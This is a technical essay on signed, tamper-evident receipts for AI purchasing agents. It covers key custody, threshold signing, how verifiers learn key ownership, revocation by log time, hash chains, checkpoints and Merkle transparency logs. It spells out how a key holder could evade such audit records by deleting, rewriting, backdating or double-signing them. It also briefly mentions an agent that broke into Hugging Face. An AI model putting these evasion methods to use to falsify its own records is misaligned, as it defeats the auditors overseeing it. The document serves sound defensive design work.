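The digital tachograph in a lorry records driving and rest times. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a recording unit connected to the gearbox by a secured sensor. Drivers, haulage companies, workshops and the police each have their own type of smart card, so a company that owns a lorry doesn't get every kind of access to the unit. The unit also records attempts to tamper with it.

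The input is again the weak point. If someone interferes with what the sensor measures, even a recording unit that works correctly will store false movements. *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph* (2018) explains that the newer smart tachograph compares motion data from the vehicle with satellite positioning because people can manipulate sensor data to avoid monitoring. A second source of data can help with false movements in a way that a stronger signature on the sensor data could not.

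In the late 1990s, the British trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that a government-commissioned study, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, had warned that the smartcard system then under discussion would lead to "wholesale forgery". That was a forecast about a proposal, and the official descriptions of both devices show only which frauds the authorities prepared for, so neither source shows how common each fraud is.

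An auditor of AI agents could make a test purchase by placing an order of known value through the purchasing agent, getting the payment details from the recipient, and checking whether the firm's receipt matches them. This works only if the firm can't recognise the test order and treat it specially.

### An outside company that signs fingerprints

A firm that hands its signing key to an outside company might keep its customers' payments confidential by sending the company only a fingerprint (hash) of each receipt to sign. Toraman's format suits this arrangement because its signature covers a fingerprint. Farley requires the signer to work on the receipt's full text and forbids hashing it beforehand, so an outside signer would have to see the payment amounts.

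The firm can no longer copy the key, provided it kept no copy when it handed the key over, but it still writes every receipt. A receipt's fingerprint doesn't reveal whether the amount is €900 or €9,000, so the outside company will sign either. An employee or a compromised harness with the firm's login for the signing service can also get the false r4 signed. Stealing the key now requires breaking into the outside company. That company's staff are a new risk, because they could sign receipts the firm never wrote unless the company's hardware and procedures prevent it.

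The outside company can also add its own date and keep a list of the fingerprints it has signed, all without seeing the payment. If each request must also state the receipt's place in the sequence, the company can refuse to sign a second time for r4's place. The firm could then no longer get a true version signed on the day of the payment and a false one a month later, though it could still submit the false version first.

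A reader may also mistake the company's signature for an endorsement of the contents. Under Farley's rules for evidence from other parties, a second key counts as independent corroboration only if the verifier has outside grounds to believe that the first signer doesn't control it. A signing company in the purchasing firm's own group would fail this test.

### An outside company that observes the payment

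The outside company learns much more if the payment order goes through it. The connection between the firm and the bank is normally encrypted, so a company that only relays the data can't read the amount. To let the outside company read it, the firm has to send the order to that company, which opens its own connection to the bank, forwards the order and writes the receipt from what it forwarded.

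For an order that takes this route, neither a compromised agent nor the firm's employees or management can change €9,000 to €900 on the receipt. This is because the firm no longer chooses the text; taking away its key alone was not enough to prevent the change.

The firm can still pay by a route that avoids the observer. Kodathala's remedy for evasive agents would help if only the observer held the login for the bank account, although the firm might open another account. The observer also depends on the firm for its fees and could collude with it. Finally, the observer sees only the order and the bank's reply, so if the firm tells it that the finance director approved the payment, the director's name on r4 rests only on the firm's word.

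The drawbacks are that the outside company reads the customers' payments and that payments stop if its service fails. Its employees can also falsify receipts, so the auditor has to check how the company protects the key as well.

### A key in two halves

Threshold signing divides a key among several holders so that a set number of them must take part in each signature. In the smallest case, 2-of-2, the firm has one half and an outside company the other. Ed25519 allows this because its arithmetic consists of sums. The firm draws a secret number *a*₁ and the outside company draws *a*₂. They publish *A* = *a*₁*B* + *a*₂*B* as the joint public key. The matching secret key would be *a*₁ + *a*₂, but nobody ever computes it. To sign a receipt *M*:

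1. The firm draws a fresh random number *r*₁ and computes *R*₁ = *r*₁*B*. The outside company does the same with *r*₂ and *R*₂.
2. Each sends the other a fingerprint of its *R*. Only when both fingerprints have arrived do they reveal *R*₁ and *R*₂, so neither can choose its value in response to the other's.
3. Both compute *R* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ and *k* = H(*R*, *A*, *M*).
4. The firm computes *S*₁ = *r*₁ + *ka*₁ and the outside company *S*₂ = *r*₂ + *ka*₂. They add the results to get *S*.

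The pair (*R*, *S*) passes the ordinary check, because

*SB* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂)*B* + *k*(*a*₁ + *a*₂)*B* = *R* + *kA*

Ordinary Ed25519 reuses *r* when it signs the same receipt again, which would be dangerous here. If the firm used the same *r*₁ twice while the outside company changed *R*₂, the two sessions would have different values of *k*, and the outside company could subtract one *S*₁ from the other and solve for *a*₁.

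The other danger is at set-up, when a dishonest firm could wait for the outside company to announce *A*₂ = *a*₂*B*, pick a number *x*, and announce *A*₁ = *xB* − *A*₂ as its own half. The joint public key would then be *xB*, and the firm could sign alone with *x*. To prevent this, each side must first prove that it knows the secret behind its half, for example by signing a message with it, which the firm couldn't do for the rigged *A*₁.

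A thief or employee who copies the firm's half of the key can't use it to sign offline. The outside company can't invent receipts in the firm's name, as it could if it held the whole key. But if the outside company receives only *k*, it adds its part to any receipt the firm chooses, including the false r4. It does the same for a compromised harness that can start a signing session.

To stop management from producing a false receipt, the outside company has to see the payment as well as the receipt, and refuse to sign when they differ. It shouldn't refuse merely because an amount is over the customer's limit, since that would remove the record the auditor needs. Refusing the payment beforehand would enforce the limit. The firm can also withhold its own half of the signature, and then there is no jointly signed r4.

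Larger schemes let any two of three holders sign, so losing one share doesn't stop the system. If the firm controls two of the three shares, it can again sign alone. The finished signature looks like any other Ed25519 signature, so the auditor needs separate evidence of who held the shares.

### The six arrangements compared

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can order a signature | Who chooses the text | Who can replace or destroy it | Whom it protects against |
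|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Anyone who can run code there | Anyone who can run code there | The harness, or whoever controls it | The firm, or an intruder in the process | People with no access to the process |
| In the operator's separate process or proxy | Administrators of the signer's machine | Programs that the firm connects | The harness if it reports events; the proxy if it observes them | The firm | An agent trying to steal the key; an agent trying to falsify the text only if the signer observes the traffic |
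| In the operator's hardware module or cloud key service | Nobody, if the firm created the key inside | Accounts and programs that the firm permits | The program making the request | The firm's administrators | Key thieves and employees without permission |
| At an outside company that sees only a fingerprint | The outside company, unless its hardware prevents it | Anyone with the firm's login; the outside company | The firm | The outside company; the firm can change supplier | Key thieves at the firm and employees without the login |
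| At an outside company that observes the payment | The outside company, unless its hardware prevents it | The outside company | The outside company, from the order it forwards | The outside company; the firm can change supplier | The agent, employees and the firm, for payments that take this route |
| Split between the firm and an outside company | Neither can copy the whole key | Both together | The firm, unless the outside company checks the text against the payment | Either can stop the signing by destroying its half; a new joint key takes both | Thieves with one half and the outside company acting alone; the firm only if the outside company observes the payment |

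## How a verifier learns whose key it is

The auditor can check r4 against a public key, but a public key is 32 bytes with no name in it. Before the auditor treats r4 as the firm's statement, someone has to say that the key belongs to the firm, and the auditor has to decide whether to believe that claim.

Toraman leaves this step to the parties involved. The verifier brings a keyring, a set of public keys it already trusts, and the draft offers no way to find an issuer's key. A receipt's outer envelope can name the issuer, but that name is only the signer's claim. The verifier may also bring an identity manifest, which lists the keys each agent is allowed to use. If a receipt was signed with a trusted key that isn't on the agent's list, the result is UNTRUSTED, which is distinct from "valid" and "tampered". Without a manifest, the auditor learns only that r4 was signed with some key on the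 keyring.

### Seven places to get the key

A verifier can get the key most easily from the firm, which can enclose it with the evidence or publish it on its website. The website is slightly better because it ties the receipts to whoever controls the site. But the firm, or an intruder on its web server, can replace the published key at any time, and only people who had saved the old one would notice. An auditor who saves the key when the contract starts is therefore in a stronger position than one who looks it up after a complaint.

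A certificate authority is a company that signs certificates, which are statements that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. For websites, the authority usually checks that the applicant controls the domain name. The weakness of this system is the number of authorities. Soghoian (2010) pointed out that the major browsers trusted hundreds of firms to certify any site, and that each firm's government could compel it to issue a false certificate.

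Authorities also make mistakes. In June 2015, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, the Chinese authority WoSign issued a certificate for github.com to an applicant who controlled only a personal page at GitHub. A review caught the mistake the next day because github.com was on a list of high-value domains. The same applicant had also obtained a certificate for a university's domain, and WoSign still hadn't revoked that one almost a year later. If authorities publish the certificates they issue, domain owners can check them for false ones.

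The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, can also carry public keys. The firm controls its own entries, but the company that runs its DNS service or the registry above it could also change them. If the answers are unsigned, an outsider may be able to plant false ones. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) consider this the most likely way that attackers redirected Iranian users to false Google sites in 2011. DNS also returns only current entries, so an auditor can't use it to find out which key the firm had on the day of r4 unless somebody kept a copy.

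A signed registry is a file that links keys to names and is signed by whoever runs it. The registry in *Notarized Agents* is a stopgap, and users may rely on a saved copy for up to 24 hours. The registry's operator could replace the firm's key with another. The firm would notice if it checked its own entry, unless the operator showed the firm and the auditor different files.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) have each organisation run a certificate authority for its own agents, with no shared registry. Other organisations accept a certificate only if the authority that issued it belongs to the organisation named in the certificate. In simulated attacks where one organisation's authority certified another organisation's agent, the attack failed 75% of the time with no defence and every time with this check. The check keeps outsiders from posing as an organisation,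 but the organisation can still certify as many keys for its own agents as it wants.

Workload identity systems, of which SPIFFE is the best known, give short-lived credentials to running programs. An authority examines each program before issuing its credential. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that this "authenticates the container and not the content". An operator would normally run the authority itself, so it could issue a credential for a substitute key, and perhaps only its own staff would notice. Otsuka and colleagues also find that commercial products for agent identity rely on incompatible trust roots, so an auditor with several clients might need a different root for each.

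The last option is a public log of keys. The firm adds every key it uses, and nobody can remove one unnoticed. The firm can still add a second key, and a thief may manage to add one in the firm's name, but anyone can see these additions. The firm would notice a thief's key if it watched the log, but someone outside the firm has to watch for extra keys the firm adds itself.

### One firm with two keys

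Suppose the auditor knows that key B belongs to the firm. The firm also has a key A, which its harness uses to sign every receipt as the payments happen, including r4 for €9,000. Before the audit, the firm signs an altered set with B, in which r4 shows €900, and gives the auditor only that set. Every signature in it is valid, and each receipt links correctly to the one before. A certificate authority could certify B in good faith, because B is the firm's key.

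If the firm had signed both sets with one key, a customer with the original r4 could have shown two conflicting receipts from the same signer. With two keys, the firm can say that key A belonged to a test system, or that it has never seen key A.

The auditor therefore needs to know which other keys the firm used for this agent. An identity manifest could list them, but if the firm writes the manifest, it can leave A out. A complete public list would include A, and the auditor could then ask for the receipts signed with A. If the firm claimed it never used A, a single such receipt held by a customer would refute the claim. If the list also showed when the firm added each key, the auditor could detect that B was created after the complaint to sign receipts dated before it. A firm that planned ahead could avoid this by registering both keys early.

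The list also has to be complete, and the firm has a reason to keep A off it. In *Certificate Transparency* (2015), a draft on public logs of website certificates, Laurie, Langley and colleagues expected browsers eventually to refuse unlogged certificates, which would in effect force authorities to log everything they issued. Chrome, Firefox, Safari, Edge and Brave now require logging, according to CLOSURE's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025). Customers and banks would have to put similar pressure on firms that run agents by refusing receipts signed with unlisted keys. But if the receipts signed with A never leave the firm's servers, nobody can refuse them, and a list of keys won't reveal them. The list also can't stop the firm from signing both sets of receipts with one listed key.

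A firm can also do the reverse and register one key under two names, such as its own and the finance director's, so that one signer looks like two. Toraman therefore tells verifiers to compare the keys themselves, not just their labels.

### From creation to revocation

The firm's software generates a secret key, and the firm registers the matching public key under its name. Before accepting the public key, the registrar should ask the firm to sign a fresh message, which proves that the firm has the secret key. Otherwise the firm could register somebody else's public key and claim receipts it never signed.

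Rotation means replacing the key at intervals, so that a thief who copies one key can't forge receipts for every period. In *Notarized Agents*, each new key gets a new label, and the old public keys stay in the registry so that people can still check old receipts. Rotation is more awkward in Toraman's format, because the sample software ties each agent to the first key label in a chain of receipts and rejects any later change as a key swap. The firm therefore has to start a new chain for each new key, and the auditor has to find out how many chains exist, which is much the same problem as finding out how many keys exist. Nguyen and Husain don't cover rotation. In any format, the firm should destroy the old secret key, because anyone who still has it can sign new receipts with old dates.

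A key's expiry date is the date after which nobody should sign with it. Until 2018, website certificates could last up to five years, and from 2020 the limit was 398 days. Workload credentials expire much sooner. An auditor may well examine r4 after its key has expired, which is no problem if the firm signed r4 before then. But the secret key still produces the same signatures after it expires, so the auditor can't tell from r4 whether it was signed before or after that date.

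Revocation withdraws a key early, usually because someone may have stolen it. Suppose the harness signed r4 on 2 March, and on 12 March the firm reports that a thief has the key. If the auditor rejects everything the key signed, the firm can get rid of r4 by falsely reporting a theft. If the auditor accepts everything dated before 12 March, the thief can date a forgery 11 March, and the firm can keep producing receipts backdated to 2 March. The auditor needs a time that neither the thief nor the firm can choose to tell the real receipts from the backdated ones.

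### DigiNotar

Even an honest key holder may not know what its key has signed. DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose certificates secured ordinary websites and government services. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and believed by the end of July that it had contained the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

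On 28 August someone publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar hadn't revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic. Investigators later counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported that the serial number of this certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records. Nobody could therefore tell how many other unrecorded certificates the intruder had issued. Browsers could check a certificate's status with DigiNotar's server, but the server returned "good" for any serial number it had no record of. From 1 September it returned "revoked" for those numbers, which blocked the unrecorded certificates without anyone having to find them.

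DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent it requests. The module signed only while a smartcard had activated the key, and DigiNotar had no records of when its staff had used the cards, apart from one card that had reportedly stayed in a vault. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the logs were on the compromised servers and that someone had tampered with them. A suspicious entry could therefore suggest what the intruder had done, but the absence of one proved nothing. The team identified 531 false certificates and said the list was not exhaustive.

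DigiNotar's software may also have been able to issue certificates that matched genuine ones in almost everything except the public key, so people could no longer rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. Industry rules required DigiNotar to revoke them all, including the genuine ones, and the company went bankrupt.

The purchasing firm would face the same difficulty after a theft if the only list of its receipts was on a server the thief had reached. It might want to stand by its genuine receipts but be unable to identify them.

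### Judging a receipt by when a log received it

An outside log can supply the missing time. *Notarized Agents* proposes that a registry revoke a key with effect from a stated moment. Verifiers then reject any receipt signed with that key if the log received it at or after that moment, whatever date is written in the receipt. Receipts that the log received earlier stay valid.

Suppose the registry revokes the firm's key with effect from 09:00 on 12 March. The rule gives the following results:

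| Receipt | Date written in it | When the log received it | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r4 for €9,000 | 2 March, 14:05 | 2 March, 14:06 | Accepted | Yes |
| The firm's later version for €900 | 2 March, 14:05 | 20 March | Rejected | Yes |
| A thief's false receipt | 11 March | 11 March | Accepted | No |
| A genuine receipt, delayed by an outage | 11 March | 13 March | Rejected | No |

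A log's timestamp can show that a certificate authority backdated a certificate, as some authorities have done. Browsers refused certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, if their start date was on or after 1 January 2016, but the issuing authority wrote that date itself. One authority, WoSign, kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after the deadline and dated them December 2015. Mozilla says it did this to get around the deadline. WoSign's certificate for my.xbniao.com has a start date of 20 December 2015 but contains a log's timestamp of 18 January 2016. WoSign must have had that timestamp before it signed the certificate, so it signed more than four weeks after the start date.

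Mozilla estimated that WoSign had backdated about 67 certificates, but it had cryptographic proof for only the three that contained outside timestamps and circumstantial evidence for the rest. WoSign first denied the backdating and later admitted to 64 cases, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group. Yet the sanction that Wilson (2016) proposed for Mozilla that October again relied on the start date, which the authority could choose.

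Chrome has since used the log's time instead. Under Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Chrome by default rejects certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, if their earliest log timestamp is after 23:59:59 UTC on 31 July 2025. A certificate first logged on 1 August fails even if the authority dated it July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) had already described a log-time cutoff for another authority, Entrust, although *Notarized Agents* suggests that no current transparency log or agent receipt system ties revocation to log time. The receipt rule is therefore better seen as a new use of an existing method, which makes it more credible.

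Google chose the cutoff date for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, but the purchasing firm may want to choose its own if it reports a stolen key. If it says the theft happened at 14:00 on 2 March, and the registry revokes the key from then, r4 misses the cutoff by six minutes and becomes invalid. If the registry instead used the time it received the report, the firm could no longer disown r4, but the thief's receipt of 11 March would stand until the firm disproved it by other means. CLOSURE favours setting the cutoff after a theft to just before the key was compromised. This works if someone other than the key holder establishes when that was. If nobody else can, the time of the report seems the better default in an audit, because the firm then bears the consequences of its own late discovery.

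The rule also doesn't protect a receipt that was never logged. If the firm sends r4 to the customer without logging it and then reports the key stolen, the customer has no independent timestamp to show that r4 was signed before the reported theft. A customer can avoid this by submitting its copy to the log the day it receives the receipt, if the log accepts customer submissions.

A late log entry can have an innocent cause. In 2026, the certificate authority certSIGN found that its software had set no limit on the delay before logging, so a small number of certificates got late timestamps. An auditor who finds a gap between a receipt's date and its log time should ask about it before assuming fraud.

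Finally, the log could give a false time. CLOSURE reports no known case in which a certificate log has done so. Chrome's rule requires only one early timestamp. CLOSURE suggests requiring all of a certificate's timestamps to be early if false ones became a problem, so that several logs would have to collude. As Educated Guesswork explains, such a timestamp is a signed promise to add the entry, so a careful verifier also checks that the log contains the entry.

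### Trust anchors

A trust anchor is the key, registry or institution that the auditor accepts without further proof. If a certificate authority vouches for the firm's key, the auditor also needs the authority's key, and usually gets it from a list supplied with a browser or operating system. Checking a signature on that list would require yet another key. Adding signatures shifts trust to another party but does not remove the need for it. This helps the auditor if trust shifts away from the firm, which has a stake in the contents of r4.

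| Where the key comes from | Trust anchor | Does the anchor have a stake in r4? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence bundle or the firm's website | The firm | Yes |
| A certificate authority | The authority, and whoever put it on the list of accepted ones | Usually not, though the firm may be its customer |
| The domain name system | For signed answers, the key at the root of the system; for the content of the firm's entries, the firm | The firm does |
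| A signed registry | The registry's operator | Only if the firm or an ally runs it |
| An authority run by each organisation | The firm's own authority | Yes |
| A workload identity system | The issuing authority, normally the firm's own | Yes |
| A public log of keys | The log's operator and those who check its work | Only if the firm or an ally runs it |

Auditors must also trust the log's clock if revocation depends on log time, and the chip's maker if the design uses security hardware. Both are in addition to whichever anchor they already rely on.

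## How hash chains, timestamps and public logs limit rewriting by the key holder

Even if the auditor has confirmed that the key behind r1 to r5 belongs to the firm, the firm could have removed or rewritten receipts before handing them over. Five valid signatures don't show whether there was a sixth receipt. Most of the formats therefore link each receipt to the one before it.

### What a chain of fingerprints catches

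In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on all the records before it. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record, its fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

where H is a hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each receipt also carries the previous fingerprint. For the last two payments, *h*₄ = H(*h*₃, r4) and *h*₅ = H(*h*₄, r5), so r5 fits only behind one particular version of r4.

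Suppose a database administrator who doesn't have the key wants to hide r4. Changing its amount would invalidate its signature, even without a chain. Deleting r4 would leave four valid signatures, but r5 contains *h*₄, while the receipt now before it has the fingerprint *h*₃. Swapping r2 and r3 would also break the links. Adding the chain to the signatures therefore makes it possible to detect deletions and reordering by people without the key.

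Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on a prototype that records agents' actions. They tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The chain exposed every reordering, nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later event pointed back to it. The attacker in these tests apparently didn't recompute the later fingerprints, since doing so would have left a consistent chain. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions therefore applies to an attacker who is careless or lacks a key that the format requires.

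### Deleting r4 with the key

The firm has the key, so it can delete r4 in three steps:

1. It removes r4 from the set.
2. It moves r5 up one place and replaces the *h*₄ inside it with *h*₃. Call the result r5′.
3. It computes a new fingerprint for r5′ and signs it.

| Place | Original chain | Rewritten chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r1, with *h*₁ = H(*h*₀, r1) | unchanged |
| 1 | r2, with *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, r2) | unchanged |
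| 2 | r3, with *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, r3) | unchanged |
| 3 | r4, with *h*₄ = H(*h*₃, r4) | r5′, with *h*₄′ = H(*h*₃, r5′) |
| 4 | r5, with *h*₅ = H(*h*₄, r5) | nothing |

All four signatures and all the links in the rewritten chain are valid. The chain has none of the six faults that Toraman says a verifier must look for, which include broken links, gaps, duplicate positions and a change of key.

Sequence numbers don't stop the firm from removing records, because the firm writes the numbers. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the developer of a receipt tool, gives the example of an agent that acted three times and a log that holds only records 0 and 2. The checking software reports that record 1 is missing. This works if whoever removed record 1 couldn't renumber record 2. The tool also marks the end of each sequence, but a key holder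 can sign a new end marker too.

If thousands of receipts came after r4, the firm would have to redo them all, but that would be quick. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds per event to write and chain a record in Python on one Apple computer. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a million records takes under a minute, plus the time to sign them. Halo-record needs no key to make its chain, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild it. Its developer, Kuan, concedes that the operator can delete the records of an embarrassing day and re-seal the chain, according to Help Net Security.

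Truncation, which means cutting receipts off the end, is easier still. To hide r5, the firm hands over only r1 to r4 and signs nothing new, so even the administrator without the key can do it. Toraman requires every chain to start from its first receipt, which exposes a missing beginning, but the remaining receipts don't show whether later ones were removed. A verifier with nothing to compare them against must therefore report that question as unanswered.

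Both methods fail if someone outside the firm has kept the right receipt. A customer with the original r5 can show that it sat in place 4 and contained *h*₄, so a receipt for r4's place must have existed, even if the customer never received r4. All but one of the remaining defenses in this section give outsiders something to keep, and the exception is older than all the agent formats.

### Keys that change with every entry

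In the 1990s, cryptographers worked on the related problem of protecting a log on a machine that an intruder may later take over. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed continually replacing the key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) combined changing keys with a hash chain, and Bellare and Yee (2001) applied key replacement to access logs.

The machine starts with a secret key *K*₁. For each entry, it does the following:

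1. It computes a tag for entry *i* with the key *K*ᵢ. The tag is an HMAC or something similar, so checking it takes the same key.
2. It computes the next key, *K*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*K*ᵢ).
3. It erases *K*ᵢ.

Suppose an intruder takes over the purchasing firm's server at 15:00, after r4. The server then holds only *K*₅. The intruder can tag anything from the fifth entry onwards but can't change r4, because that requires *K*₄ and nobody knows a practical way to reverse a hash function. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator also relies on this property, called forward security. The intruder can still cut entries off the end, unless the verifier has another way to know how many there were.

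The method doesn't restrain a firm that created *K*₁ and kept a copy. The firm can compute *K*₂, *K*₃ and *K*₄ from that copy and write a new r4 with a valid tag. Erasing a key helps only if every copy is gone, and the firm can't prove to an auditor that it has none left.

Schneier and Kelsey's design has an untrusted machine that writes the log and a trusted machine elsewhere that also holds the first key and can check the tags later. This gives the auditor somebody other than the firm to ask, but the untrusted machine must still have erased its own copy of the key at the right time. John Kelsey wrote in a mailing-list post, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) also object that, in schemes based on shared keys, the public can't check the tags and the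 trusted server has to remain available. Later versions use digital signatures, which anyone can check, but a firm that kept the first secret key can still recreate the later keys.

*Event auditing system*, the patent on the Schneier–Kelsey method, observes that the problem largely disappears if the untrusted machine has a fast and permanent connection to the trusted one, because it can then send every entry there as it is made. Machines often lacked such a connection in the 1990s. An agent that pays bills through a bank is online anyway, so its operator can send something to an outsider after every payment. The remaining questions are what to send, to whom, and what the outsider should check.

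### A time from outside

A timestamp authority has less to do than any other outsider. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described such a service in 1991, and the IETF published a widely used protocol for it, RFC 3161, in 2001. The firm sends the authority only the fingerprint of r4, so the authority never sees the payment. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the fingerprint and time together, and returns the result.

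Such a stamp exposes late rewriting just as a log's time does. If the firm signs a €900 version of r4 only after the customer complains, it can't get a stamp dated 2 March for that version.

The firm can get around this by preparing the false version early. On 2 March it signs one r4 for €9,000 and another for €900, has both stamped within the same minute, and later reveals whichever suits it. The authority can't notice, because it receives two unrelated fingerprints, and the protocol doesn't require it to publish a list of what it has stamped. The firm doesn't need to foresee a complaint, because it could program the harness to make a second, harmless receipt for every payment over the limit, which would take one more request each time.

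The authority could also give a false time. Haber and Stornetta addressed this by linking each stamp to earlier ones, so the authority would have to rewrite other customers' stamps to insert a backdated one. Stamps under RFC 3161 are not linked, so the auditor has to trust the authority's clock and the security of its key.

One stamp can cover a whole chain, since *h*₅ depends on all five receipts. *waxseal*, a logging tool for agents available on PyPI, lets users anchor the latest fingerprint this way through RFC 3161, the OpenTimestamps service or the version-control program git. But a firm with two chains can get the latest fingerprint of each one stamped as easily as it could two receipts. To stop that, the outsider has to keep a record of what the firm has sent.

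### Lodging the count and the latest fingerprint

A checkpoint consists of the number of entries in a log and its latest fingerprint at a given moment. At 15:00 on 2 March the firm lodges the checkpoint (4, *h*₄) with an outside company, which files it under the firm's name and the chain's name. The auditor later gets the checkpoint from that company and compares it with the receipts from the firm:

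- If the firm has deleted r4 and moved r5 up, the fourth receipt has the fingerprint *h*₄′ instead of *h*₄.
- If the firm has changed r4 to €900, the fourth fingerprint again differs.
- If the firm hands over only r1 to r3, the count is too low.

Halo-record uses the same two numbers. Kuan calls the party that stores them a witness and, according to Help Net Security, plans to fund the project by running a witness service. Kuan also warns that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers.

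The firm can rewrite a payment's record only until the next checkpoint. For r4, recorded at 14:05, that window is 55 minutes with hourly checkpoints and 9 hours 55 minutes with a daily one at midnight. For a payment at a random time, the window averages half an hour with hourly checkpoints and half a day with daily ones. The agent that broke into Hugging Face averaged roughly 147 actions an hour. At that pace, hourly checkpoints would leave up to 147 actions open to rewriting, and daily ones up to 3,520.

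Even a daily checkpoint is frequent enough to stop a firm that starts rewriting records only when the customer complains weeks later. Neither interval is short enough to stop software that falsifies a receipt while writing it. The firm could also claim an outage and skip the 15:00 checkpoint while it decides what to do about r4. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that someone has to monitor whether checkpoints arrive on time. The firm's contract with its customer could specify what happens when one is late or missing.

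Emirdag's draft tries to enforce a short window by having an independent custodian receive every record and reject any that the operator captured more than 300 seconds before submitting it. The custodian also checks the record's place and its link to the previous record, so it would refuse a second record for r4's place. But the capture time comes from the operator's clock, and the draft requires only that capture come after the action, without limiting how long after. The firm could hold r4 back for a week, write in a new capture time and submit it within 300 seconds. The custodian would see a week between the action and the capture, or no gap if the firm also falsified the time of the action.

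Toraman's format also has a checkpoint, but the firm signs it with one of its own keys, and the draft doesn't specify how often to make one or who should receive it. A firm that wants to hide r5 can withhold both r5 and the checkpoint that counts it, or hand over an older checkpoint, which stays valid. The checkpoint limits what the firm can hide only if an outsider received a copy when it was made.

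A chain can be longer than a checkpoint without conflicting with it. If the auditor has the 15:00 checkpoint, which covers four receipts, and the firm presents five, the counts differ because r5 came later. The difference is harmless as long as the fourth fingerprint is *h*₄. Toraman reports that the project's own software still returns the same failure for an honest, longer chain as for a real conflict. Verifiers can't tell from a real conflict whether the cause was a deletion, a second history or a mistake by the signer, and the draft forbids them to name one. It also forbids them to draw any conclusion about the chain from a checkpoint they couldn't authenticate, because otherwise anyone could discredit an honest firm by sending the auditor a made-up file.

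The outside company can't make this comparison because it has only pairs of numbers. Suppose the firm rewrites r4 at 16:00 and lodges a checkpoint for the rewritten chain at 17:00, after r5. The company sees the count rise from 4 to 5, as expected. Only someone who has the receipts and both checkpoints will discover that the first checkpoint doesn't match the rewritten chain. An auditor who asks for only the latest checkpoint will miss the change.

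### Trees that prove a log has only grown

A transparency log solves this with a Merkle tree, in which a computer joins fingerprints in pairs until one is left, the root. Here is the tree for a small log with only r1 to r4 in it:

```
               N1234 = H(N12, N34)
              /                   \
     N12 = H(L1, L2)        N34 = H(L3, L4)
       /        \             /        \
     L1          L2         L3          L4
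   = H(r1)     = H(r2)    = H(r3)     = H(r4)
```

The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) explains that such a tree supports two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that r4 is in this log, the log's operator supplies L3 and N12. The verifier computes L4 from r4, joins it with L3 to get N34, joins that with N12, and checks that the result is the root the operator signed. The verifier doesn't need to see r1, r2 or r3.

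A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. When r5 arrives, the new root is H(N1234, L5). A person who saved N1234 at 15:00 needs only L5 to check that the new root includes the old one unchanged. If anybody had changed r4 in the meantime, hashing the saved N1234 with L5 would not produce the new root.

Both proofs stay small because doubling the size of the tree adds only one fingerprint. A million entries is just under 2²⁰, so an inclusion proof takes at most 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof takes at most 21, or 672 bytes. With a plain hash chain, proving that the latest fingerprint covers an early entry takes the fingerprint of every record since, about 32 megabytes for a million records. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a 2009 paper by Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, makes the same comparison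 for a log of 80 million events. Proving that one randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, compared with about 3 kilobytes with their tree.

Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest and that auditors would keep demanding consistency proofs. These proofs are small, so an auditor can request one every minute without downloading the log.

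Emirdag uses a hash chain instead of a tree and argues that the custodian's signed statement of a record's fingerprint and place in the chain gives "the same structural guarantee" as an inclusion proof from a tree. That claim seems too strong, because the statement shows only that the custodian once accepted the record at that place. To show that the record is still in the log a year later, the custodian would have to supply every link added since.

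### When the log's operator shows two versions

The log's operator may not be honest, especially if the firm pays it for its service. It can equivocate by keeping two trees, so that the customer's tree contains r4 for €9,000 and the auditor's tree contains the €900 version. Both people get valid inclusion proofs, and they also get valid consistency proofs because the operator only adds records to each tree.

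If the customer and the auditor compared roots, they would discover that the operator had shown them different logs. The operator signed both roots, and the two can't belong to the same log, so together they prove the fraud. But the people who check a log usually don't know one another.

Witnesses, independent parties that countersign a log's checkpoints, do the comparing for them. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed, asks for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one, and signs only if the proof is valid. An honest witness can therefore sign checkpoints from only one of the operator's two trees after they diverge.

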